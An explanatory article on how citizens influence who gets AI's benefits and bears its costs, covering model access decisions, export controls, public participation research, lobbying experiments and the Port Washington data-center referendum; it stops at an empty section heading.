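# How citizens influence who gets AI's benefits and who bears its costs

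## What is being distributed, who decides, and how the public can take part

AI distribution is how access to artificial intelligence (AI), the money it earns, and its costs and harms are divided among people, regions and countries. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google collects huge amounts of text, images and computer code, much of it other people's work, and uses them to train a model, the program that answers questions and carries out tasks. Models are trained and run in data centers, which are buildings full of specialized chips. The largest data centers use as much electricity as a city. The developer sells access to the model, and any profit belongs to its shareholders.

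People who want a say in how AI's benefits and costs are divided can vote, sign a petition, write to an official, join a campaign or answer a government's request for comments. These acts are collectively called policy engagement. How much they can achieve depends heavily on the decision, because different bodies decide who gets a model, who pays for a power line and who owns a company, and citizens elect only some of those bodies.

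### Four questions about gains and costs

Access to the strongest AI systems depends partly on price and partly on permission, and the company that built a system normally sets both. In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Anyone may use Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments companies use to meter use), according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mythos 5.2, which lacks some of Fable's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, is available only to organizations that apply through a verification program. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its models with strong hacking skills, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

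Governments can overrule an AI company's decisions about who may use its models. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its earlier models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer instead of sorting users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the order as the first known US use of export controls, the rules on what may pass to foreigners, against a particular frontier model. The department lifted the order 18 days later.

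AI companies' profits belong to their shareholders, except for what a government takes in tax or in stock. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take stock through a one-time 50% tax on the shares of the biggest AI companies. The shares would go into a new sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that belongs to the state (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). Less than a month later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* that 69% of respondents in a US survey supported such a transfer. Congress has not enacted the bill, and public support in a poll cannot make it law.

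AI companies buy licenses for training material from some publishers and rights holders, but they copy a great deal of other work without paying, arguing that copyright law allows it. If a company needs permission before it copies, authors can sell that permission. Authors are in a weak bargaining position if the company may copy unless they object, because most will never hear about the copying in time.

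Of the burdens AI creates, the cost of electricity is the most complicated to divide. When a utility builds a power plant or a transmission line to serve a data center, a regulator decides how much of the expense the data center pays and how much other customers pay. The data center's neighbors live with the noise, the water use and the loss of farmland, though their local government may also collect a good deal of property tax. Workers whose tasks a model takes over can lose wages or jobs. Safety failures, such as fraud or a cyberattack that a model made easier, can hurt people who have never used AI.

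### Who decides, and which of them a citizen can vote for

| Who decides | What they settle | Can a citizen vote for them? |
|---|---|---|
| Company boards | Release, prices, safeguards, licensing deals | Only as a shareholder, and votes usually follow the number of shares |
| City and county councils | Zoning, permits and local tax breaks for data centers | Yes, and some places also allow a public vote on the project itself |
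| Utility regulators | How power companies divide new costs among customers | In about ten US states; elsewhere politicians choose them |
| State legislatures, governors and attorneys general | State safety, employment and consumer law, and its enforcement | Yes, though a few states appoint the attorney general |
| National legislatures | Copyright, taxes, ownership, and preemption (overriding the laws of a lower level of government) | Yes |
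| National agencies | Export controls, detailed rules, enforcement | No; presidents or ministers choose their heads |
| Courts | What existing law, such as copyright, already permits | Rarely; many US states elect judges, but presidents appoint federal ones |
| Foreign governments | Whether their companies' models and chips may cross the border | No |

A "yes" in the last column can mean that the public has a lot of influence or very little. A small town's seven-member council may decide on one data center at a time, in a meeting that residents can attend. A member of the US House of Representatives answers to about 760,000 people and casts one of 435 votes on a copyright bill, which the Senate and the president must also approve.

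Citizens have the least influence over decisions made in other countries. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that during the June suspension some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off the models a "kill switch". No European voter could remove the officials who held that power. Americans could at least vote on the president who appointed those officials, but they had no text to comment on because, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the government had not published the order.

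### Voting, advocacy and consultation

Citizens can vote on AI in two ways. They can elect officials, but those officials will decide many things besides AI, so a vote for a candidate carries little information about any single issue. They may also vote on the question itself, through a ballot initiative (a proposed law that goes to voters once citizens gather enough signatures) or a referendum (a vote to keep or reject something a government has decided or proposed). Researchers have measured the chance that one ballot settles a result, and it is small. But an official who fears losing many votes may change course before election day.

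Advocacy is any attempt to persuade the people making a decision, including letters, calls, petitions, protests, donations and membership of a group that does these things full time. Organized groups can pay lobbyists and lawyers and work on an issue for years. An individual's letter usually arrives while such groups are working on the same issue, so it is hard to tell what effect the letter had by itself.

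In a consultation, the government chooses the question, the deadline and the form of reply. Consultations vary widely in legal force. Under US notice-and-comment procedure, an agency that wants to make a binding rule must generally publish a draft, take written comments and answer the significant ones, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency fails to do so. An agency that requests information without a draft rule does not have to answer the responses.

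The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich democracies, has measured how many people use these channels and how much people expect from them. The averages below cover 33 member countries in 2025 and come from its *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026).

| Activity | Did it in the past year | Believe it has moderate or significant influence on government |
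|---|---|---|
| Voting in an election | 44% | 68% |
| Signing a petition | 23% | 43% |
| Posting political content online | 15% | 32% |
| Contacting a politician or official | 10% | 35% |
| Demonstrating | 9% | 37% |
| Answering a public consultation | 8% | 39% |
| Attending a town hall meeting | 7% | 35% |

The OECD also asked the same people how likely a government would be to adopt the opinions expressed in a public consultation on reforming a policy area if they took part in it. Only 32% thought it likely (6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10), the same share as in the 2023 survey, according to the OECD's *Governments must better engage all citizens to tackle growing gaps in trust* (2024). Slightly more people in the 2025 survey, 39%, expected a government to change a policy that most people opposed, and 42% expected it to regulate new technologies such as AI appropriately, according to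 the OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026).

These beliefs could be too pessimistic or too optimistic, because most of the people who hold them had not answered a consultation in the past year. They also don't cover the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, since it is not on the list of participants in the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026).

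### What each level of participation commits a government to

Some of the doubt about consultations comes from people expecting more than a government offered. This difference is usually described with the Spectrum of Public Participation, developed by the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a professional body for people who run such exercises. Each of its five levels pairs a goal with a commitment to the public, and IAP2 (2022) is still the standard version.

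At the lowest level, "inform", officials give people balanced and objective information but don't collect their views. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) gives the example of the 1935 US law that created the Federal Register, the official journal in which the government prints its orders and regulations. Citizens could read what the government had decided but had no channel for replying. In 1946 Congress required the government to take comments before final rules took effect.

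That duty belongs to the next level, "consult", where officials collect feedback and promise to listen, acknowledge concerns and explain how the feedback influenced the decision. In 2024, for example, a US Commerce Department agency requested comments on open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, and received 326 replies. Aaronson and Moreno compared this request with similar exercises in Australia and Colombia and concluded that none of the three governments showed people what had become of their comments. If so, none of them met even the "consult" standard.

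"Involve" means working with the public throughout, so that the options reflect people's concerns. The English city of Cambridge did something like this in 2024 with design guidelines for its northern neighborhoods. Residents answered surveys and pinned comments to a map, and the city drafted five design principles from their responses, then asked them for another round of input, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026).

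Under "Collaborate," the public works with officials to develop the options and choose the preferred one, and officials promise to follow the public's advice as far as they can. Few examples fit this description fully. Bertelsmann Stiftung describes a fairly close one from Chile in 2021, when the Senate and two outside organizations brought together a representative group of 514 people for three days to discuss policy priorities. It is only a loose fit because an earlier national consultation had already selected the priorities.

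The public's answer is binding only at the top level, "empower", where the commitment is "We will implement what you decide". A binding local vote on a data center is one example.

IAP2 is revising the scheme. It asked practitioners about its proposals in a survey that closed on June 17, 2026 (IAP2, 2026), and a working group sent IAP2 final recommendations in late July. The largest change would remove "inform" from the list of levels, on the grounds that one-way communication gives nobody influence over a decision. IAP2 had not yet adopted the changes when a consultant who had worked on them wrote *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (JPW Communications, 2026).

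Officials may also practice a different level of participation from the one they announce. Roos (2026), in *It is a sham process with participation*, interviewed 75 residents of municipalities in the Norwegian Arctic about land-use planning and identified ten forms of participation. Only two let citizens influence decisions, and those decisions concerned matters less important to the sustainability goals that the planning law is meant to serve. The interviews record how residents saw the process, and officials might describe it differently, but the findings suggest that having many channels for participation doesn't necessarily give citizens much influence.

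### Why influence is hard to prove

Counterfactual influence is the difference between what was decided and what would have been decided without public engagement. Nobody can observe the alternative decision. A council that rejects a data center after a crowded hearing may have disliked the project all along, or the developer may have lost its financing that week. Campaigners have reason to claim credit, and officials have reason to credit voters and keep quiet about lobbyists. Governments also keep poor records of what they did with public input. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* describes the effect of participation on policy as "often limited or difficult to assess", and lists missing feedback among the causes.

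Three questions help to sort the stronger claims from the weaker ones.

1. Did the decision-maker move from a position already stated? A draft rule, a declared preference or an earlier vote supplies a baseline. Without one, persuading an official looks the same as agreeing with them.
2. Is there evidence that engagement, and not something else, caused the move? Good evidence would be an official document that gives public opposition as the reason, or a similar place where nobody campaigned and the decision went the other way. Timing alone is weak evidence, because court rulings, lobbying, elections and costs often press on the same decision in the same month.
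3. Did the change last and alter who gains or pays? A moratorium, a temporary legal halt, may expire with nothing settled. A data center that one county turns away may go up in the next, which moves the burden without reducing it.

The June suspension of Anthropic's models illustrates these questions. Washington clearly changed its policy, first banning foreign access and then lifting the ban. The commerce secretary's letter, as Sobhan reported it, tied the reversal to Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols and report malicious activity. That suggests a bargain between a company and a department. European lawmakers had complained publicly before the reversal, but there is no sign that public engagement caused it. Customers regained access, but the change may not last because the secretary kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

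These questions will miss some real influence. A company that expects a fight may never file its application, and a minister who expects a backlash may never publish the plan, which leaves no stated position to measure a change against. In *Impact of Citizen Engagement*, a European Commission study, Rosa (2026) traces several similar indirect routes, such as changes in how an institution works, and suggests that the effect on policy may be larger than it looks. Much of the study's evidence comes from public administrations that ran participation exercises and were pleased with them, which is a reason for caution. Indirect influence surely exists, but nobody has shown how much of it there is.

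## What a single vote, letter or comment changes: the measured effects

Researchers can estimate the difference a letter or comment makes when many officials face the same choice. If a lottery decides which legislators hear from constituents, those who heard nothing show roughly what the others would have done without the contact. Estimating the effect of a vote in an election doesn't require an experiment, because the counting rules are known and the only unknown is how other people will vote.

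### The chance that one ballot decides

Suppose N other people vote yes or no on a proposal. One more ballot is pivotal only if the others have tied or if its side is one vote short. Before the count, a forecaster can spread probability over the possible yes shares, which run from 0 to 1. Call the height of that curve f. The probability that the share lands in a narrow band is f multiplied by the width of the band. With N voters the possible shares lie 1/N apart, so the band around an even split is 1/N wide, which gives:

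chance of a pivotal vote ≈ f(0.5) / N

A rule, such as a coin toss or the defeat of the proposal, then settles the tie, so the chance that the extra ballot changes the winner is about half this figure.

If the forecast is a bell curve with expected share m and standard deviation s (roughly, the typical forecast error), then f(0.5) = (0.4/s) × exp(−(m − 0.5)²/2s²). When the forecaster expects an even split (m = 0.5), this equals 0.4/s.

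Few towns have good polls, so the forecast for a local vote has to be wide. For a vote with 4,000 ballots, about the size of the data center vote in Port Washington, Wisconsin, an expected even split and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points give f(0.5) = 0.4/0.10 = 4. The chance that one vote decides the result is then 4/4,000, or 1 in 1,000. In a statewide race with 3 million votes, polls might narrow the standard deviation to 3 points. Then f(0.5) is 13.3, and the chance is about 1 in 225,000. The table adds some less even contests, and all its forecasts are illustrative assumptions.

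| Votes cast | Expected yes share | Standard deviation | f(0.5) | Chance of a pivotal vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 50% | 10 points | 4.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4,000 | 60% | 10 points | 2.4 | 1 in 1,650 |
| 4,000 | 65% | 5 points | 0.09 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 3 million | 50% | 3 points | 13.3 | 1 in 225,000 |
| 3 million | 53% | 3 points | 8.1 | 1 in 370,000 |
| 3 million | 60% | 3 points | 0.05 | 1 in 58 million |

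In a US presidential election, a vote changes the outcome only if it decides the voter's state and that state decides the electoral college. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, multiplied the probabilities of these two events, using state forecasts from a week before the 2008 election. They estimated that the average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where a vote was most likely to be decisive, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

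Some philosophers have put the chance that one vote decides an election far lower. A formula from Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky treats each voter as a weighted coin whose bias the analyst knows. If 3 million voters each have a 50.5% chance of choosing yes, the formula gives a probability of less than 1 in 10⁶⁰ for a tie. But no real forecaster knows the bias that precisely, and once the forecast allows for a true figure of 49% or 52%, the probability returns to roughly f(0.5)/N. In *On the probability of being decisive* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2012), the philosopher Jason Brennan allowed that Gelman's approach might be right but complained that Gelman had never shown where the other one went wrong.

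The philosopher Toby Ord has since offered an answer, which *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (Gelman, 2024) reproduces. Ord assumes only that the forecast has a single peak. His reasoning is roughly that if the peak lies on the favorite's side, the curve rises from zero to the 50% mark, so its height there is at least its average height over the underdog's half. That average is the underdog's chance of winning divided by 0.5. The chance of a pivotal vote is therefore at least twice the underdog's chance, divided by the number of voters. If the underdog has a 10% chance in a state with 3 million voters, the chance of a pivotal vote is at least 1 in 15 million. The bound covers single-level elections, so it doesn't apply directly to the electoral college.

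A small chance of deciding a vote can still be worth acting on, because the number of people affected grows with the number of voters. If the better outcome is worth b on average to each of N people, one ballot's expected value to all of them is N × b × f(0.5)/N, or f(0.5) × b, which doesn't depend on N. In the close town vote above, an outcome worth $50 a head gives each ballot an expected value of about $200 to the town, or $100 after allowing for how ties are settled. *Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007) uses this idea to explain why people who care about others bother to vote. A voter who misjudges which outcome is better does the same amount of expected harm.

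When people vote for a candidate, the effect on policy also depends on what the winner does in office. Matsusaka (2025) compared state legislators' votes on particular laws with how their own constituents voted on the same laws in referendums. The results fit the theory that voters get representation by electing people who already share their views, and gave little support to the theory that legislators follow their constituents because they fear losing the next election. Pressure may therefore move legislators less than voters expect, which is a reason to pay attention to candidates' views on AI before they are elected.

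### Calls and emails to legislators

The economist Lucy Page cites a 2018 survey in which 23% of Americans said they had contacted an official in the past year and 40% in the past five years. Few experiments have tested whether contacting officials works, and Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University ran two of the best known.

The earlier experiment took place in New Hampshire, where supporters of an anti-smoking bill emailed a randomly chosen group of state legislators. The paper's conclusion, reprinted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), called the effect "substantial". *Writing Your Representatives*, a later review of the evidence on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts it at 20 percentage points from an average of about three emails per legislator. (A footnote there gives 12 points, which appears to be the Michigan result described below.) Three emails may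 be a lot for a New Hampshire representative, who has only about 3,000 constituents and probably receives few messages about most bills.

In 2011 a Michigan coalition was campaigning for a law requiring every public school to adopt an anti-bullying policy. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2014) describes an experiment run as part of that campaign. A consulting firm phoned constituents of randomly chosen legislators, described the bill, and connected anyone willing to help directly to the legislator's office. The researchers aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls per legislator over two weeks, and none for a control group. They balanced the groups by party, chamber, past votes on bullying bills and other factors. Legislators assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the final bill than those in the control group.

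The number of calls made no detectable difference. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) suggests that state legislators hear so little from constituents on most issues that a handful of calls is enough to influence them. That may be right, but Michigan has only 148 legislators, and the experiment split them into four groups, so it could easily have missed a real difference between 22 calls and 65. The experiment also can't show what one call does, because the smallest planned number was 22.

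If a campaign reaches 20 legislators and each becomes 12 percentage points more likely to vote its way, it gains 2.4 votes on average. Those votes change a bill's outcome only when the margin is that small.

Bergan also warned that the bill was relatively obscure and that the parties had not taken clear positions on it. Calls would presumably matter less, he said, on a famous or polarizing issue. The bill did have opponents, including some Republicans who thought it would promote gay rights. Bergan and Cole tested whether the effect of calls differed by type of legislator and found no difference that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

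Daniel Butler and David Nickerson's 2011 study in New Mexico tested the effect of giving legislators survey results from their districts, which represent constituents more broadly than messages from a few motivated people do. They surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in summer 2008 and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote as their constituents wanted. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, pointed out that the original analysis did not account for legislators sharing the results with colleagues. If they did, some legislators in the other half also had the information, and comparing the two halves would not measure its full effect.

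The New Mexico legislators apparently did not know what their districts thought, and changed their votes when they found out. A letter-writing campaign can't show legislators what their districts think as well as a survey can. People who write letters are not a random sample, so a campaign may win a legislator's vote while misleading them about the district.

### Experiments in which persuasion failed

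*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. The lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators technical information about pending bills, but there was no detectable increase in support for the bills in any of the experiments.

The most informative of them took place in a Southern state. A disabled veteran and former legislative intern met legislators in their offices and briefed each of them on four of 16 bills to help veterans. Legislators in his group cosponsored 13.5% of the bills, compared with 16.3% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between the bills, the researchers estimated an effect of −1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1. That makes a gain as large as the one in Michigan very unlikely, although cosponsoring a bill is not the same as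 voting for it.

The other three experiments covered college funding in a Northern state, with about 200 legislators in each. The lobbyists sent fact sheets and asked legislators to tweet their support. At most 3.4% of legislators in any group did, and nobody did in the last experiment. With so few tweets, these experiments are weak evidence about how legislators would vote.

In the Southern state, a nonpartisan legislative staffer gave the same briefings as the veteran to a different random group of legislators, who cosponsored 26.7% of the bills. Camp and colleagues concluded that legislators trust information more when it doesn't come from an advocate, but the staffer's estimated effect, after adjustment, was only 4 points with a standard error of 3.1, so chance could explain it. Their better evidence is an earlier experiment with the same staffer, in which similar briefings made legislators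 about 60% more likely to support a bill.

These null results do not contradict the Michigan finding, because the lobbyists supplied expertise, while the Michigan callers showed a legislator that voters in the district cared about the bill. A 2020 experiment by A. Yan compared the two sources more directly. According to Camp and colleagues, a call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. This is the closest thing to a replication of the Michigan experiment and it points the same way, though it is weaker support than two clear results would be.

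### Why more messages may not mean more influence

Email and online forms have made it easy to send thousands of messages, and a message that takes little effort to send reveals little about how much the sender cares. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* surveyed state legislators to test how they react to the number of messages. More messages made no difference to their responses on prominent issues and made them less responsive on lower-profile ones. The survey recorded how legislators said they would respond, which may differ from how they vote.

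Citizens Count's *Want to influence votes in the NH House?* compared online testimony in 2025 with the recommendations that New Hampshire House committees made after 963 public hearings. People registered an opinion more than 170,000 times. Committees sided with the majority of that testimony after 49% of hearings. The rate was 64% when fewer than ten people had registered an opinion, and about a third when 100 or more had.

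The bills that drew more than 1,000 sign-ins mostly concerned subjects such as vaccines, abortion and education, on which legislators had probably made up their minds, so their outcomes don't show that large numbers put legislators off. Party explains a lot of the rest. Online testimony was mostly favorable on 81% of the bills that Democrats sponsored but only 44% of the Republican ones, and Republicans held most committees by a seat or two. Someone who comments mainly in support of the minority party will usually lose, whether or not anybody reads the comments. The House also voted down a bill that would have required committees to report how public comments had influenced their recommendations, partly because members thought it would be a burden.

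Variety among supporters may help a bill more than the number of letters. Cohen, Struthers and colleagues found that bills were more likely to pass committee when they had letters of support from smaller, less politically active groups, particularly when the groups differed from one another. A legislator who sees a farm group and a city charity on the same side learns that support is broad, which 500 copies of one letter don't show. But a bill with broad appeal would also attract a mixed set of supporters, which may explain part of the pattern.

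US federal agencies must answer significant comments on a binding rule, but a point does not become more significant when a million people repeat it. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) found that agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, and did not appear to do the same for other commenters. *Lost in the Flood?*, a later study by Steven Balla and colleagues, found that the US Environmental Protection Agency was less responsive to mass comment campaigns, in which one group organizes many identical or nearly identical comments, than to longer, more technical comments.

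Businesses can afford lawyers and engineers who write the kind of comment an agency has to answer, which would produce this pattern even if the officials had no sympathy for business. Part of the measured gap could also come from differences in what commenters request. A company may want a later deadline, which the agency can easily grant, while a mass campaign often wants the agency to abandon the rule or make it much stricter. Either way, an individual who wants to influence a federal rule probably does better to send one specific fact the agency lacks than to add a name to a form letter.

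### Access to the people who write the laws

Donors have an easier time getting heard in person. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with a political organization that asked 191 congressional offices to meet local members who had donated to campaigns. The organization told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were donors. Senior policymakers in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often.

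Only the information about donations varied, so the experiment rules out the usual objection that donors get meetings because they are better connected or better informed. It doesn't show that the meetings changed any votes. Camp and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a single briefing does much, though they note that lobbying may matter more earlier, when members and staff are still drafting a bill. Access to senior staff is useful at that stage, which is over by the time a constituent phones before the final vote.

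Bergan, in an advice article drawing on this research, warned that policymakers may discount the opinions of constituents who disagree with them. If so, messages work best on officials who are undecided, or who lean the sender's way but do not expect anyone to notice.

### Whose preferences become policy

All of these experiments measure the effect of pressure on a single decision. Other research covers many decisions at once and examines whose preferences became policy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) collected 1,779 proposed policy changes on which pollsters had surveyed Americans between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income, counted the major interest groups for and against it, and recorded whether the government adopted it within four years.

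Gilens and Page found that policies with more middle-income support were adopted more often, but the effect of that support almost vanished once their model included the preferences of the affluent and of interest groups. They concluded that economic elites and organized business have "substantial independent impacts" on policy and that average citizens have little or none. They also found that policy strongly tends to stay the same. When about 80% of the public wanted a new policy, they got it only about 43% of the time.

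Their critics mostly accepted the data but disputed what the model could show. Middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things, so Peter Enns argued in 2015 that ordinary people get the policies they want most of the time, even if the government is really responding to the rich. Gilens replied the same year that this "democracy by coincidence" was not enough. The disagreement is partly about values, namely whether people who get the policies they want by luck count as represented. It also matters in practice, because if the government is responding to the rich, ordinary people lose out whenever the two groups want different things.

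J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien re-examined the same proposals in *When Do the Rich Win?* and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about nine in ten. Where they disagreed, the affluent side won only slightly more than half the time, a much smaller advantage than "little or no independent influence" suggests. But a count of wins gives a trivial proposal the same weight as a major tax cut, and it leaves out proposals that no pollster asked about.

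Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that the Gilens and Page model would understate the influence of middle-income citizens by a wide margin. When two groups' preferences are closely correlated, as they are in the Gilens and Page data, a regression has trouble separating their effects, and small errors in measuring one group's opinion can lead it to attribute some of that group's influence to the other. Gilens published a rebuttal in 2016 that objected to the details of the simulations.

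A 2021 systematic review by Elkjær and Klitgaard, summarized in *Writing Your Representatives*, found that studies of this kind reach very different answers depending on their statistical approach. The claim that ordinary Americans have no influence does not look well supported. The weaker claim that affluent people and organized business have more influence than others has held up better, and Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests one way this could happen.

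Public attention seems to keep representatives' votes closer to what their constituents want. *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention* (2024) analyzed 666 votes in the US House of Representatives from 2005 to 2018. Members were more likely to vote against their constituents' preferred position the more money they received from groups on the other side. This effect was significantly larger when unrelated events such as natural disasters distracted the public. The timing of a disaster doesn't depend on what a bill contains, so this comparison is better evidence than a correlation between money and votes.

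### Applying the results to AI

None of the experiments on legislators involved an AI bill. The closest match is a little-known state bill on a subject where the parties have not yet taken sides. Many AI bills start out that way, and a couple of dozen calls from real constituents could plausibly move some votes on them. The research does not cover city councils and utility regulators, which settle most disputes over data centers. Councils are small and local, so a few residents might influence them even more than they would a state legislator, though this is a guess.

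Congress is harder to influence. *Writing Your Representatives* reports that a member typically received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013 and may get about 3,000 now. Extrapolating from the experimental results, it estimates that a campaign of 19,000 messages would have a 1% chance of changing the outcome of one vote in Congress. Counting volunteers' time as a cost, it estimates that passing a federal version of California's SB 53, an AI safety law, would cost about $58 million, compared with about $3.1 million to pass a bill in California.

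Those estimates give only a rough sense of scale. They rest on two bills, neither controversial nationally, and they assume that each extra message adds to the effect, although Bergan and Cole detected no added effect from calls beyond the first 22. According to the post, its model applies only to campaigns of normal size. A federal AI bill opposed by a large industry lobby is also the kind of issue on which Bergan expected calls to have less effect.

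The research on interest groups is also hard to apply because businesses often take opposing sides in fights over AI, while Gilens and Page treat organized business as a bloc on one side of a proposal. Publishers and record companies want AI developers to pay for training material, and other industries worry about their electricity bills. If a citizen and a large company want the same thing and get it, the average effects measured in Michigan or New Hampshire cannot show how much each contributed.

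This evidence doesn't cover several of the most important decisions, such as a company board choosing when to release a model, a judge deciding a copyright case, or an official banning a model's export without first publishing a draft. But the findings on voting apply directly to ballots about AI, because the formula for the chance that one vote decides the outcome doesn't depend on the subject. In a close town vote on a data center, each resident has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of casting the deciding vote.

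## Local votes on data centers in the United States

Until 2026 hardly any American town had voted on a data center. Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, described the April 7 vote in Port Washington, Wisconsin, as the first of its kind. Although the referendum passed, the campus that provoked it is still under construction. Bonatesta (2026), writing for the online election encyclopedia Ballotpedia in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 47 local measures that voters around the country had decided by the end of November 3. Voters favored limits on data centers in 46 of them.

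### What a town gives up and what it can refuse

Most people who benefit from an AI data center live elsewhere. The Port Washington campus, a $15 billion project by the developer Vantage Data Centers, will occupy local land but serve OpenAI and Oracle, which have customers and shareholders all over the world. Milwaukee's public radio station, WUWM (2026), reported that Vantage had acquired 672 acres and planned four data centers on 500 of them, and that some farmers and homeowners had already left. The neighbors who stay have to live with the noise and water use.

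Electricity costs spread further because a utility recovers them from customers across a whole region. Krawczyk (2026), in *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*, described a fear that utilities will build gas plants and power lines for data centers that never open and leave households with the bill. Some states have responded with "large-load tariffs", special rates that make the biggest users pay for the grid expansion they need, but town councils have no say over those rates.

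A town controls land use and its own money, so it can refuse to rezone farmland for industry, keep land it owns, deny a tax break, or attach conditions to a deal with a developer. All of these powers came up on ballots in 2026. But a town has only the powers its state allows, and the state can also limit which of them voters may use directly.

The Port Washington vote was about one kind of tax break, the tax incremental district. Suppose a site is worth $10 million before anyone builds on it and $1 billion afterwards. The city, county and schools keep collecting tax on the original $10 million. Tax on the other $990 million goes into a separate fund, which pays for roads, pipes and similar work or reimburses a developer who paid for it. Once the fund has covered those costs, the district closes and local governments collect tax on the full value.

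Vantage is paying about $175 million up front for infrastructure in Port Washington. *Judge Dismisses Challenge To Port Washington Data Center Subsidy* (Schulz, 2026) reports that opponents calculated the city would then give the company more than $458 million in reimbursement and interest over 18 years. The city replied that no other taxpayer is putting money into the district, and that it expects to receive the extra tax revenue once the district closes. Both claims can be true. Residents lose years of tax revenue only if Vantage would have built without the district. The opponents said the project didn't need the subsidy, but nobody outside the company can easily check that.

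### Port Washington's petition

The residents' group Great Lakes Neighbors United collected about 1,000 signatures for an ordinance on future tax districts, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). It submitted the petition on November 13, 2025. Under Wisconsin's direct legislation procedure, a council that receives a valid petition must adopt the ordinance unchanged or send it to the voters.

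The city attorney doubted that the ordinance was legal, and in a court filing, *Answer and Affirmative Defenses* (2026), the City of Port Washington said that officials "largely agree" with the business groups that opposed it. But a Wisconsin court precedent bars a council from judging whether a petition's proposal is valid, so on December 16 the council put the ordinance on the April ballot.

In January the Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce and several real estate and construction groups sued to stop the vote. They argued that state law gives the power over tax districts to the council and a review board, and that the ordinance never defined a "large capital expenditure". Judge Adam Gerol refused to block the vote and put off ruling on whether the ordinance was legal until after the election. "People have a right to vote," he said, according to Ziehm in *Judge refuses to block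 Port TIF referendum*.

A referendum in Port Washington concerned a proposed ordinance that would require majority voter approval, in a general or special election, before the city could create or approve certain tax districts. The ordinance would cover any district that requires a large capital expenditure, has a base value of $10 million or more, or has project costs above $10 million. The City of Port Washington's *Notice of Referendum* (2026) explained that a "no" vote would leave the council free to create districts as before.

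Residents voted yes by 2,710 to 1,371, or 66.4%, according to the City of Port Washington's *Certification of the Board of Canvassers* (2026). The yes side won eight of the nine wards and tied 2–2 in the ninth. Turnout was about 51% of registered voters, according to TMJ4's *Port Washington voters handily pass referendum giving them a voice*. The margin was 1,339 votes, so no single ballot came close to deciding the result. The few people who organized the petition had a much larger effect, because there would have been no vote without them and, judging by the city's filing, the council was very unlikely to pass such an ordinance by itself.

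The vote did not affect the project that had angered people. The petition's preamble mentions very large districts "currently under consideration", but by April the council had approved the district for the campus and Vantage had been building for months. Wisconsin law would probably have blocked a more direct challenge to the project, because voters there cannot use direct legislation to repeal an existing ordinance or change procedures set by state law.

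In September Judge Gerol dismissed a suit in which Great Lakes Neighbors United challenged the existing tax district. On October 19 he dismissed the business groups' suit against the ordinance, though they can still appeal (Schulz, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Suit Opposing Port Washington Residents New Power*). Christine Le Jeune, who founded the residents' group, complained that citizens had to raise thousands of dollars to defend a vote they had already won. In December a judge ruled that the city had failed to respond properly to a neighbor's request for records about the data center, and awarded the neighbor damages (Gaul, 2026, *Port Washington neighbors say data center records ruling against city validates their concerns*).

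None of this stopped construction. Campos (2026) reported in *Port Washington residents get first look inside Wisconsin's $15-billion Vantage data center* that residents toured the site in September. The campus may still miss its planned opening in the second half of 2027, but for another reason. The Russian trade site ServerNews, relaying a report in The Register, wrote in *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (2026) that a regulator had not yet approved the power infrastructure the campus needs.

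### A ban in California and lost seats in Missouri and Ohio

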